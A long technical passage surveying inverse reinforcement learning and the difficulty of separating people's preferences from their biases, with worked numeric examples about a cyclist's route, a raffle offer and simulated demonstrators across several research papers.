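Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "degenerate" for the pairs that contain the indifferent planner or one of the two short-sighted planners. An analyst can construct these pairs for any policy without learning anything about the person. The pair whose planner takes the highest immediate reward is similar to the reward log π, which also fitted every policy by making planning unnecessary, except that this planner makes no errors.

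Data from more environments don't help, because an unrestricted planner can respond to each environment differently. The indifferent planner lists what the cyclist does in each one. An assistant therefore can't exclude any reward function, including the one under which its own plan does the most harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem showing that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

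### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, as scientists usually do, doesn't solve the problem. The paper measures the complexity of a planner and reward by their Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, and suppose its program is a million bits long. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward gives a program for the policy. A few more instructions, such as "ignore the reward and return this policy", turn the policy into a degenerate pair. If these additions take 100 bits, the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100 bits, so they are always among the simplest explanations. (This assumes a programming language in which the additions are short, as they are in ordinary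 languages.)

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds little complexity. A program that minimises effort is about as long as one that maximises the negative of effort. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a cyclist who dislikes effort and plans well from one who loves effort and always chooses the worst plan.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, though they present this as a conjecture. A sensible account of someone's biases would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects the price they will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and a record of the choices doesn't settle the disagreement. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more briefly that preferences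 and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so the additional information must come from another source.

These arguments show that the sensible explanation is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour, and human behaviour is itself extremely complex. If that behaviour results from wants and a flawed planning process, the shortest program for it may well contain both, just as a short program for the positions of the planets would contain the law of gravity. The law implies more than any list of positions does, but that doesn't make it a worse explanation of them. If the shortest program does contain both wants and planning, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the sensible one. Even a slight difference could matter, because if each extra bit halves the prior probability of an explanation, 20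 extra bits make it about a million times less likely.

This objection weakens the conjecture, but it assumes that the brain keeps wants and planning separate enough for a short program to do the same. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) instead expects that anything an algorithm can easily extract from a policy will mix preferences, beliefs and biases. The objection also doesn't resolve the sign reversal, because the program is about the same length with either sign.

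Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes the degenerate pairs in the table, but an analyst could get around this requirement by using one of them in half the states and another in the rest.

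### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how well they plan. Analysts can't infer these from behaviour alone, but some are very weak. For example, assuming that the cyclist would rather be less tired is enough to rule out the sign reversal.

Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, instead of assuming a particular bias. In the earlier problem with 10 states and 4 actions, each observed policy supplies 30 numbers. If the reward depends only on the state, each new task adds 10 unknowns, which leaves 20 numbers for learning the planner, or 1,000 over 50 tasks. But if the reward can also depend on the action, each task adds 40 unknowns, more than the 30 numbers it supplies, so no number of tasks is enough.

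Even with enough tasks, a planner that minimises the reversed reward in every task still fits the observed behaviour perfectly. Shah and colleagues consider two ways to exclude this planner. One is to include tasks in which the analyst knows the reward. These tasks also rule out the indifferent planner if people with different known rewards behave differently in the same environment. The other is to assume that people plan fairly well, so that the learned planner should stay close to an optimal one.

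Another approach is to look at how someone makes a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely hand can beat. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want him to win because she is attracted to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two goals are opposites, but they lead to the same action. An observer could distinguish them by seeing whether her calculation used the cards or Bob's confidence, provided that the observer knew what each part of the calculation represented.

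Armstrong also discusses labelling a few examples, such as telling an algorithm that the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices is a bias. In his optimistic scenario, these labels help the algorithm understand psychology papers and fiction, which then provide many more examples. In his pessimistic scenario, the labels don't generalise, because this bias resembles a taste more than it resembles other biases, such as hindsight bias. A reader commenting on the same article suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since a bias often affects the two differently.

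### A neural network that learns to plan

Shah and colleagues tested their two approaches on simulated people. Their planner was a value iteration network, a neural network that approximates ten rounds of Bellman's recursion by passing values between neighbouring squares of a grid. It learns from data how the values should spread. Every step is differentiable, so an algorithm can calculate how a small change in the network or the rewards would affect the predicted policy, and then adjust either one while the other stays fixed, or both at once.

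The environments were grids of 14 by 14 squares with walls, in which moves sometimes slipped sideways. Seven squares had positive or negative rewards. The researchers simulated an optimal planner and five biased ones:

- The naive hyperbolic discounter set off for a large reward but stopped at a smaller one on the way.
- The sophisticated hyperbolic discounter foresaw this temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route around it.
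- The myopic planner looked only a few steps ahead and missed distant rewards.
- The overconfident planner overestimated the chance of the most likely outcome and walked close to penalties.
- The underconfident planner underestimated that chance and took long detours.

They also made a noisy version of each of the six, which chose by softmax.

The known-rewards version trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards and then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The near-optimal version was given none of the rewards behind its 8,000 policies. It first trained the network to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal planners and used this network to initially estimate the rewards. It then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together.

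For comparison, the researchers also trained the same network to imitate either optimal or Boltzmann-rational planners and kept it fixed while inferring the rewards. They scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred reward and measuring how much true reward the resulting plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows the results averaged over the demonstrators with and without noise.

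| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimal planning | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

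Both learned planners beat both fixed networks on average, but mostly because they adapted to noise. An analyst who assumed optimal planning for the noiseless demonstrators and Boltzmann rationality for the others would have scored 85.7%, almost as much as the near-optimal version. This choice would have been easy because the data included the probability of every action, so the analyst could see directly which demonstrators were choosing at random.

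There is better evidence that the known-rewards version learned a systematic bias. It scored 98.5% and 98.8% on the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated discounters, against 77.3% and 74.5% for the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality. These two demonstrators account for nearly all of its advantage over that network in the "with noise" column. The near-optimal version scored 75.8% and 77.0% on them, so it gained little from adapting to their discounting.

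### The cost of an approximate planner

The network was also worse at planning than an ordinary algorithm. To measure the effect, Shah and colleagues replaced it with an almost exact calculation that assumed optimal planning. For the optimal demonstrator, this raised the score to 98.1%, from 86.9% for the known-rewards version and 88.5% for the near-optimal one. (Their text gives 86.2% for the near-optimal version, but their table gives that figure to a variant that adjusts the network and rewards in turn.)

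The exact planner also beat both learned planners on all five biased demonstrators without noise, although its assumption was wrong for each of them. Imprecise planning therefore hurt performance more here than ignoring the bias did. The result reversed when choices were noisy, with the exact planner scoring 8.7% on the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and both learned planners scoring about 91%.

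These scores are a lenient test of reward inference. Shah and colleagues suggest that an algorithm can do well by finding the square with the highest reward, since the optimal plan is to go there and stay. It could misjudge the other six squares with little effect on its score.

The data also far exceeded what any real person could provide. At least half the squares in each grid were open, so 8,000 policies describe one demonstrator's exact choice probabilities in at least 784,000 positions. None of the data came from humans. Better neural planners would reduce the approximation error but not the number of observations needed.

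### Accurate predictions from a useless reward

The near-optimal version depends heavily on its initial training. The score fell from 86.4% to 2.6% when the network and rewards both started out random and were adjusted together. It was 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred reward hardly depended on what they did.

But this untrained version predicted behaviour best. The researchers moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and checked how often each model predicted the demonstrator's actions. Starting from random values gave an average accuracy of 69%, compared with 61% for the near-optimal start and 60% for the version with some known rewards. The exact planner was right only 24% of the time, barely better than guessing among five actions, although it recovered rewards very well when there was no noise. (Several actions are often equally good in these grids,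 which makes high accuracy difficult.)

So a flexible planner can improve held-out fit, even in slightly different environments, while making the inferred reward useless. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* explains that people attribute preferences to someone in order to satisfy those preferences, and that the attribution that best serves this purpose need not be the one that best predicts behaviour.

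### Many demonstrators, one reward

Some researchers let only part of the planning rule vary. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes the consistency of someone's choices a function of the state rather than a constant, so a chess player can be modelled as reliable in openings and erratic in endgames. This introduces a new ambiguity in the reward, because someone who picks two actions equally often in a state may value them equally or may just be choosing carelessly there.

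Observing several people who want the same thing can reduce such ambiguities. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih et al., 2022) estimates each demonstrator's skill in each state while learning a single good policy from all of them. The method outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, but it doesn't infer a reward.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extend this idea to the maximum causal entropy model. Demonstrator i acts on the reward r + εᵢ, where r is common to everyone and εᵢ is a personal deviation, and chooses with precision βᵢ:

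πᵢ(a|s) ∝ exp(βᵢ Qᵢ(s,a))

The soft Bellman equation gives Qᵢ from the personal reward. To update the shared reward, the algorithm compares each demonstrator's feature totals with the model's predictions and gives more weight to precise demonstrators. If all the deviations are zero and all the precisions are 1, the model is the same as the standard one.

The data can't fully separate the shared reward from the personal deviations. For example, adding a point to the shared reward for the yard and subtracting a point from each personal deviation changes nobody's behaviour. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalise large squared deviations in their neural-network version, which pulls the shared reward towards the average of the personal rewards.

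Averaging removes errors that differ between people but keeps the ones they share. Suppose three cyclists all value the yard at −1. If their individual errors make them appear to value it at −1.5, −1 and −0.5, the average is still −1. But if they share the false belief that the gate is shut one evening in eight, each appears to value the yard at about 0.01, and the average is also about 0.01.

In the simulated tests, the deviations were random and centred on zero, so they mostly cancelled out. With five demonstrators on a grid, the method earned 30.3% more reward on average than the standard model, which can only match the average demonstrator because it pools everyone's data. In the illustrated example, noisy and biased demonstrators visited one corner too often, so the standard model inferred a high reward there. The new method largely corrected this error. The researchers examined the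 inferred reward itself only in this grid environment.

They also combined recordings of a trained program and skilled human players on two Atari video games. Modelling the two sources separately raised the average score by 17% over the same algorithm without personal deviations or precisions. This doesn't show that the method corrected human biases. The human players had scored higher than the program, but training on their recordings alone gave very poor results because the recordings came from web browsers, with different colours and timing from the test environment.

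### Learning what a driver notices

Another intermediate approach keeps the planner rational but limits what it takes into account. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that a driver notices a set of objects C, such as parked cars and patches of ice, and plans as if nothing else existed. The value of noticing C is

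V(s, π_C) − |C|

where π_C is the best policy for the simplified scene, V is what that policy really earns in the full scene, and |C| is the number of objects. So attention costs 1 point per object, and a driver should notice an object only if doing so improves the plan by more than that.

Habits also affect attention. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look for ice everywhere, while someone from southern California may overlook it. The model gives each type of object i a weight λᵢ and sets the probability of noticing C to

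P(C|s) ∝ exp( V(s, π_C) − |C| + Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(s,C) )

where φᵢ counts the objects of type i in C. The driver chooses C once, at the start of a trip. The likelihood of a recorded trip is therefore an average over all the sets the driver might have noticed:

P(trip|λ) = Σ_C P(C|s₁) Πₜ π_C(aₜ|sₜ)

The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers on small grids and fitted each driver's weights to 125 trips. They recovered the weights for ice and traffic cones well but had trouble with parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is 100 points, compared with 10 for a cone. If noticing a parked car prevents an otherwise certain crash, the log odds of noticing it are about 99 plus its weight. The simulated weights ranged from −50 to 50, so every driver would notice the car and the trips would contain almost no information about the weight. Biases that rarely cause serious harm are therefore easier to measure.

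They also fitted a reward-based model to 100 trips by a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice. This model assumed full attention and allowed a bonus for driving on ice, another for ice between cones, random errors and an unknown discount factor. It fitted much worse than the attention model. The driver crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often, but the fitted model visited only one and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

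A compensating reward could have fitted better, but it couldn't have fully reproduced this driver's behaviour. Someone who overlooks ice at the start of a trip overlooks it throughout, so their earlier actions help predict later ones even when the current state is known.

Banerjee and colleagues then used ten traffic scenes from Waymo, a driverless-car company. They simplified attention to one other vehicle at a time and estimated three weights, which depended on the vehicle's position, its direction and whether it was on a collision course. For 215 simulated drivers, 80 nine-second recordings were enough to recover the weights reliably. The other cars followed routes recorded from real traffic, but a program drove the car under study. The analyst also knew the reward and used the same model that generated the behaviour. No one has yet tested whether the method can measure what human drivers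 notice.

### People who repeat themselves

People often repeat the same suboptimal choice. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who takes route A to work four days in a row although route B is better. If the analyst knows the reward, the standard model still predicts B on the fifth day, because it treats each choice as an independent random draw.

Their alternative assumes that a person draws a whole policy at random and then sticks to it:

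p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of the policy, and β sets how strongly people favour good policies. A further setting controls how random the individual policies tend to be. The analyst updates this distribution over policies by Bayes' rule as actions are observed, and so learns a person's habits from their earlier actions without having to specify the bias.

For example, suppose route A is worth 1 point less than route B. The softmax gives A a probability of 27% every day. Suppose instead that 27% of people take A on nine days in ten and the rest take B on nine days in ten. After seeing someone take A once, the analyst should give that person a 72% probability of taking A the next day. After seeing them take A four days in a row, the probability is 90%.

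Real policies are too numerous to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns 1,000 random numbers into a policy. The training rewarded policies that did well and kept them varied. They trained a second network on 50,000 policies simulated by the first to predict an individual's next action from their earlier ones. Training the two networks required no human data.

They tested the predictions on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a computer game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Each recording lasted about three minutes. In all three kitchens, the new model predicted actions nearly as well as a network trained on other people's games, while the Boltzmann-rational model did no better than random guessing.

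Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, and this exaggerates the difference. When the researchers excluded these actions, the Boltzmann-rational model improved but still came last of the three. They also tried starting from random policies, without any information about the reward. This appeared to work well, but its predictions were poor once the "stay" actions were excluded. Knowing the reward therefore did help predict people's actions other than "stay".

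Laidlaw and Dragan also used the model to train artificial partners for the game. These did better than partners trained with the Boltzmann-rational model, but their teammate in the test was a program that imitated human players.

The reward was known throughout, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward inference to future work. They expect a more accurate model of behaviour to give more accurate rewards, but repeated choices would also be less informative under such a model. Suppose the analyst doesn't know whether route A is worth 1 point more or 1 point less than route B. If each day's choice is an independent softmax draw, four days on route A multiply the odds that A is better by 55. If people stick to their habits as in the example, the same four days multiply the odds by only 2.7.

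## What data can tell the competing explanations apart?

A person can take €2 in cash now or a raffle ticket with an even chance of winning an €8 voucher, which would arrive in two weeks. If a euro in either form is worth 1 point and the person doesn't discount, the ticket is worth 4 points. The standard model then predicts that they take the cash 12% of the time, but they actually take it 80% of the time.

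At a temperature of 1, a share of 80% means the cash is worth 1.39 points more than the ticket, so the ticket is worth only 0.61 points to this person. Most of the extensions in the earlier sections can lower the ticket's value from 4 to 0.61 by changing one number. A discount factor of 0.39 per week gives 4 × 0.39² = 0.61, and hyperbolic discounting at a rate of k = 2.76 gives 4/(1 + 2 × 2.76) = 0.61. The value is also 0.61 if the person thinks the chance of winning is only 7.7%, has an entropic risk aversion of α = 1.13, or dislikes the shop and values its €8 voucher at €1.23.

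To explain the choices by a short planning horizon, the analyst has to make two changes to the model. Someone who looks less than two weeks ahead gives the ticket no value, and at the usual temperature they would take the cash 88% of the time. To bring that down to 80%, the analyst also has to lower the sensitivity of choices to value (the inverse of the temperature) from 1 to 0.69.

### Changing the offer

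The explanations agree about the original offer but not about variations on it. The table gives the predicted share of choices for the cash.

| Explanation | Draw and voucher today | Sure €4 voucher in two weeks | Sure €4 voucher today | Person learns the true odds | Prize is a €16 voucher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounting, γ = 0.39 | 12% | 80% | 12% | 80% | 68% |
| Hyperbolic discounting, k = 2.76 | 12% | 80% | 12% | 80% | 68% |
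| Believed chance of 7.7% | 80% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 68% |
| Risk aversion, α = 1.13 | 80% | 12% | 12% | 80% | 80% |
| Voucher worth 15 cents per euro | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Short horizon, sensitivity 0.69 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

If the person still takes the cash 80% of the time when there is no delay, neither discounting nor a short horizon can be the reason. If they still take it that often when a sure €4 voucher replaces the ticket, the reason isn't a false belief or risk aversion. These differences are so large that ten choices are usually enough to detect them. An analyst who checks whether the person takes the cash in at least five of the ten will confuse 80% with 12% less than 1% of the time.

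Pessimism and risk aversion predict the same response to both changes. Telling the person the odds separates the two explanations, if the person believes what they are told. Doubling the prize also works, and doesn't require the person to believe anything new. With α = 1.13, an even chance of a prize of any size is never worth more than (log 2)/α = 0.61 points to the risk-averse person, who therefore ignores the increase. The pessimist values the new ticket at 1.23 points and takes the cash less often. About 100 choices would normally reveal the difference.

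People may also have several of these traits at once. Leaving risk aversion aside, the ticket's value is 8 times the product of three quantities: the value of a euro of voucher, the believed chance of winning and the discount weight. The original offer reveals only this product. Someone who thinks the chance is 25% and has a discount factor of 0.55 also takes the cash 80% of the time in that offer. They take it 50% of the time if the draw is today and 68% if the voucher is sure but delayed, which matches no row in the table. The offer of a sure voucher today reveals what a euro of voucher is worth to them, and the other offers then reveal the belief and the discount weight. But this only works if all three quantities stay the same across offers. An analyst who lets the voucher's value differ between offers can fit any pattern of choices without using beliefs or discounting.

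### Choosing the delay

None of these variations distinguishes exponential from hyperbolic discounting, because none introduces a new delay. If the voucher arrives after four weeks instead of two, the exponential model predicts that the person takes the cash 87% of the time, and the hyperbolic model predicts 84%. An analyst needs about 1,100 choices for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, even if the original 80% choice rate is exact.

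Shortening the delay greatly reduces the number of choices needed. If the voucher arrives after one week, the predictions are 61% and 72%, and about 140 choices are enough to tell the models apart. After four weeks, the ticket is nearly worthless under both models, so the shape of the discount curve hardly affects the choice.

The classic test for preference reversals delays both options equally. If the cash arrives in two weeks and the voucher in four, the exponential model predicts that the person chooses the cash 55% of the time, and the hyperbolic model predicts 49%. The hyperbolic discounter's preference does reverse, but only slightly. Telling the models apart with this test takes about 550 choices, because the stakes are small and the noise hides most of the reversal.

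Field data rarely include such delays, so economists rely on exclusion restrictions instead. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* describes a study of a programme that mainly subsidised firms' future production rather than their initial investment. It warns that many such studies assume a particular formula for payoffs, so it isn't clear how much of the estimated discount factor comes from the policy and how much from the formula.

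### One reward in two environments

A change in the transition probabilities can separate the reward for an action from the value of where it leads. The notice at the junction raised the cyclist's use of the yard from 41% to 66%. An analyst who knows the penalty for meeting a shut gate can work out γ from this rise, and one who knows that γ is 1 can work out that the penalty is 2.69. If both are unknown, γ = ½ with a penalty of 5.37 fits as well as γ = 1 with a penalty of 2.69.

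Cao and colleagues prove a general version. In each environment i, the soft Bellman equation gives the reward in terms of the observed policy and the unknown state values:

r(s,a) = log πᵢ(a|s) + Vᵢ(s) − γᵢ Σ Tᵢ(s′|s,a) Vᵢ(s′)

If the reward is the same in both environments, the two right-hand sides must be equal for every state and action. In the earlier problem with 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 linear equations for 20 unknown state values. A constant added to every reward is still undetectable in an endless task.

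The theorem requires the pair of environments to be "value-distinguishing". This means that whenever two functions w₁ and w₂ satisfy

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a) w₂(s′)

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. If so, either no reward explains both policies or exactly one does, up to a constant. The environments may differ in their transition probabilities, their discount factors or both. But they must have the same states and actions, both demonstrators must follow the standard model with the same reward, and the analyst must know the policies, transition probabilities, discount factors and temperature.

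Cao and colleagues don't give a simple way to check whether two environments meet the condition, but Rolland and colleagues give a test in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The analyst puts the coefficients of the linear equations into a matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent columns. Two environments determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states, so with 10 states the rank must be 19.

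Two demonstrators with different known discount factors can also determine the reward within a single environment, provided that their actions lead to sufficiently different places. If the discount factors are unknown, as in the work of Yao and colleagues, more demonstrators are needed. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, observing one demonstrator whose moves went astray at two different rates was enough, as was observing two demonstrators with different discount factors.

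### What more environments cannot reveal

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can determine the reward if it depends on something entirely outside the demonstrator's control, such as the weather. For example, if a cyclist's choice of route doesn't affect the chance of rain, we can't infer from those choices how much the cyclist hates rain.

This ambiguity doesn't necessarily affect predictions. Rolland and colleagues give another rank condition for checking whether every reward that fits the observed environments also predicts behaviour in a new one. They tested it on a grid with wind that the demonstrator can't control. Once they had four demonstrators in different wind conditions, more demonstrators added no information. The inferred reward was still wrong, but it gave the best policy under a new wind pattern.

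Restricting the form of the reward can also remove the ambiguity. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random, two environments gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to determine the reward. Once the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, two environments determined it exactly.

These results assume the policies are known exactly. With limited data, environments that differ only slightly are of little use, even if they pass the rank test. Suppose the analyst records 1,000 evenings in each of two environments. If the chance of a shut gate is 50% in one and 12.5% in the other, the standard error of the estimated penalty for a shut gate is about 0.25 points. If the chances are 50% and 45%, the standard error is about 1.8 points, which makes the estimate of 2.69 almost useless.

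### When beliefs change with the environment

Now suppose that the owner starts leaving the gate open more often but the cyclist doesn't hear about it. The cyclist still enters the yard on 41% of evenings. An analyst who assumes that the cyclist knows the new odds will conclude that a shut gate carries no penalty, since the odds don't seem to affect the cyclist's choices. The fitted reward reproduces the behaviour in both environments perfectly. Data from the second environment has therefore made the analyst confident in a wrong estimate of a penalty they previously knew was uncertain.

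The theorem still holds if the demonstrator's beliefs replace the true transition probabilities. In this example, the believed odds are the same in both environments, so the analyst effectively has only one environment. If the beliefs differ and the analyst knows them, for example from asking the demonstrator, the same rank calculation applies. If the beliefs are unknown, each new environment in the 10-state problem provides 30 more choice probabilities but may add 360 unknown beliefs. The unknowns then grow faster than the data unless something links the beliefs across environments, such as the fixed confusion between buttons in Reddy and colleagues' work.

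Other biases cause the same problem if they depend on the environment. For example, a person may plan four steps ahead on a quiet road and two in traffic. If one reward must explain both, the analyst has to attribute the change in planning to the reward or conclude that no reward fits. When the 10-state problem passes the rank test, the 40 equations impose 21 restrictions that a biased demonstrator will often violate, so a failure to fit is evidence against the standard model. It doesn't show which assumption is wrong, and the example of the uninformed cyclist shows that a good fit doesn't prove the model right.

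Knowing the reward helps only with the quantities that stay fixed. It didn't separate the tennis players' beliefs from their planning horizons. Similarly, in the raffle, an analyst who knows what the voucher is worth still can't tell from the original offer whether the person is impatient or pessimistic.

### Which environment to try next

Some environments reveal much more about the reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows this with two small grids that have the same reward features but different layouts. Unlimited feedback in the first grid yields a reward that also works in the second, but feedback in the second alone still allows rewards that fail in the first.

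*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore lets the learner choose a sequence of environments for the demonstrator to act in. It looks for environments where the current estimate of the reward is likely to do worst. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose the environment that would add the most information. They calculate how strongly the standard model's policy in each environment P responds to small changes in the reward weights, and store the result in a matrix H_P. Adding up these matrices for the environments already used gives H. The information gain is the largest eigenvalue of

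H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2)

It is high if behaviour in P depends strongly on some combination of weights that earlier environments revealed little about. H_P depends on the unknown reward, so the algorithm first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of it. Villin and colleagues prove that, after this warm-up, the loss from planning with the inferred reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on the number of environments.

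They tested a variant of this rule on sets of 100 random mazes with three goals. Without the warm-up, 20 demonstrations gave as good a reward as 100 demonstrations collected by cycling through the mazes. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who wanders at random in such a maze shows that no reachable square is better than the others. Choosing between environments brought no benefit when all the available ones revealed the same information.

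The simulated demonstrators followed the standard model exactly. Villin and colleagues also prove a result for demonstrators who don't, but it applies only if a single reward, close to the true one, reproduces their behaviour in every environment. Someone whose choices are slightly noisier than the analyst assumes meets this condition, but the uninformed cyclist doesn't, because the reward that reproduces their behaviour removes the whole penalty for a shut gate. Even when the condition holds, the mismatch between the demonstrator and the model leaves an error that no number of demonstrations can remove.

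The algorithm also takes the behavioural model as given and searches for information about the reward. An analyst who wants to know which bias someone has needs environments where the models make different predictions, like the one-week delay in the raffle. The questions about a chance of winning €150 in the section on risk distinguished between utility functions in the same way.

### Several people with different faults

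Another source of variation is a group of people who want the same thing but make different mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses such a group without modelling anyone's bias. The analyst sets a limit on how far each person's behaviour may fall short of the best possible total reward, and the method keeps every reward function consistent with all these limits.

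Suppose two cyclists both value the yard at −1, and the analyst knows every other reward. One thinks the gate is rarely shut and enters the yard on 66% of evenings. The other knows the odds but is risk-averse and enters on 26%. If we leave out hidden payoffs, a trip through the yard earns 0.63 points less on average than the road, so compared with always taking the road, the first cyclist loses 0.42 points an evening and the second loses 0.16.

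If the analyst knows only that the misinformed cyclist loses at most 0.42 points, the yard's reward could be anything from −1.00 to 0.47. The cautious cyclist errs in the opposite direction, so also knowing that this cyclist loses at most 0.17 points narrows the range to between −1.00 and −0.32. This excludes the reward of about zero that the standard model infers from the misinformed cyclist, because if the reward were zero, the cautious cyclist would lose 0.41 points an evening by avoiding the yard.

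Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that adding a new person never enlarges the set of possible rewards. They also show that, with rewards scaled to be non-negative and add up to 1, the set must shrink if the new person's limit is smaller than the share of time they spend on state-action pairs that nobody else visited, divided by the number of pairs that others did visit. If the others covered 20 pairs and the new person spends 10% of their time on other pairs, the set must shrink for any limit below 0.005.

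With sufficiently varied demonstrators, the method can recover rewards that make the true best policy optimal even if no demonstrator comes close to it. Likelihood methods, by contrast, tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including their mistakes. On some constructed data sets, a maximum entropy model with a separate temperature for each person keeps a fixed error, while the first method's error becomes arbitrarily small.

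The method assumes a limit on how much a bias reduces the person's reward, rather than a particular type of bias. That limit can be easier to judge, since a driving instructor may know how good a driver is without knowing why. But a limit that is too strict excludes the true reward. For example, assuming that the misinformed cyclist lost at most 0.3 points an evening would exclude the true reward of −1.

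### Intervening to find a bias

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study an observer who sees a user's choices but not their outcomes. The user repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds with an unknown probability, and learns from experience. The paper considers a static bias, in which the user misreads outcomes at fixed rates. If a user mistakes half of all failures for successes, an option that works 40% of the time appears to work 70% of the time. This user's choices have the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user whose option works 70% of the time, so no amount of choice data can tell the two users apart.

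This result holds only if the observer doesn't know how often the options work. An analyst with a record of the real outcomes could see that the option succeeds only 40% of the time and that the user picks it too often for someone who reads outcomes correctly.

Confirmation bias is different because the misreading depends on what the user already believes. The more confident someone is in an option, the more readily they dismiss its failures. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect this by making the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a sufficiently confident biased user keeps choosing it. After enough forced failures, the observer can tell from the user's next choice which type they are, with any desired accuracy. The proof assumes that both types start with the same beliefs. It remains an open question whether an observer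 could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

Forcing failures can be useless for detecting a static bias. Someone who overlooks some successes but always recognises failures sees forced failures just as an unbiased user does. The observer therefore needs some idea of the bias before choosing the test.

The table lists the explanations that are easiest to confuse, the data that can separate them, and what the analyst must hold constant while collecting those data.

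| Explanations that imitate each other | What can separate them | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| False belief and unusual reward | Accurate information about the odds, or other tasks with known rewards | The reward in the first case, the beliefs in the second |
| False belief and risk aversion | Accurate information about the odds, or a much larger prize | The attitude to risk |
| Risk aversion and unusual reward | Removing the risk | The value of each outcome |
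| Impatience and pessimism | Removing the delay but keeping the risk | The believed odds |
| Low discount factor and short horizon | Payoffs at several delays, some beyond the suspected horizon | The value of the payoff |
| Exponential and hyperbolic discounting | Several short delays, or an equal delay to both options | The value of the payoff |
| Naive and sophisticated present bias | An offer to restrict later choices, though in Odisha naive households accepted it more often | The discount weights |
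| Short horizon and false belief about later events | Stated odds, with consequences at several delays | The horizon |
| Noisy choices and weak preferences | A task with a known reward | The temperature |
| Misread outcomes and a different environment | A record of the real outcomes | The way the person misreads them |
| Good planning and bad planning for the opposite reward | One preference that the analyst already knows | The planning rule |

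## When is a more flexible model worth its cost?

An analyst doesn't always need to know why people behave as they do. If the yard's owner only wants to know how many cyclists will come through next month, any model that fits this month's choices will do. Predicting what cyclists will do once the gate is gone is harder, because the model has to respond correctly to a change. It is harder still to find a reward function for something else to act on, such as a navigation app that picks the cyclist's route. The app doesn't make the cyclist's mistakes, so it uses only the reward from the model.

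*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar distinction. For imitation, the inferred preferences don't have to be the real ones, as long as they help reproduce the behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment that shows the difference. A simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk by imitation failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs, but with a reward learned by adversarial IRL, it developed a new crawling gait.

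### A better fit and worse advice

Suppose the cyclist who thinks the gate is shut one evening in eight rides home on 100 evenings. They enter the yard on 66 evenings and find the gate shut on 33 of those, turning back 24 times and climbing 9 times. The analyst tries three models. The simplest has a single weight on effort. Another adds a separate reward for the yard, and the last adds a free parameter for the cyclist's belief about the gate. The app plans with the true odds and makes no random errors.

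| Model | Log-likelihood | Predicted yard share | Yard share if the gate is removed | Route the app picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort only | −88.0 | 57% | 52% | Road |
| Effort and a reward for the yard | −83.4 | 66% | 88% | Yard |
| Effort and a belief about the gate | −83.4 | 66% | 73% | Road |

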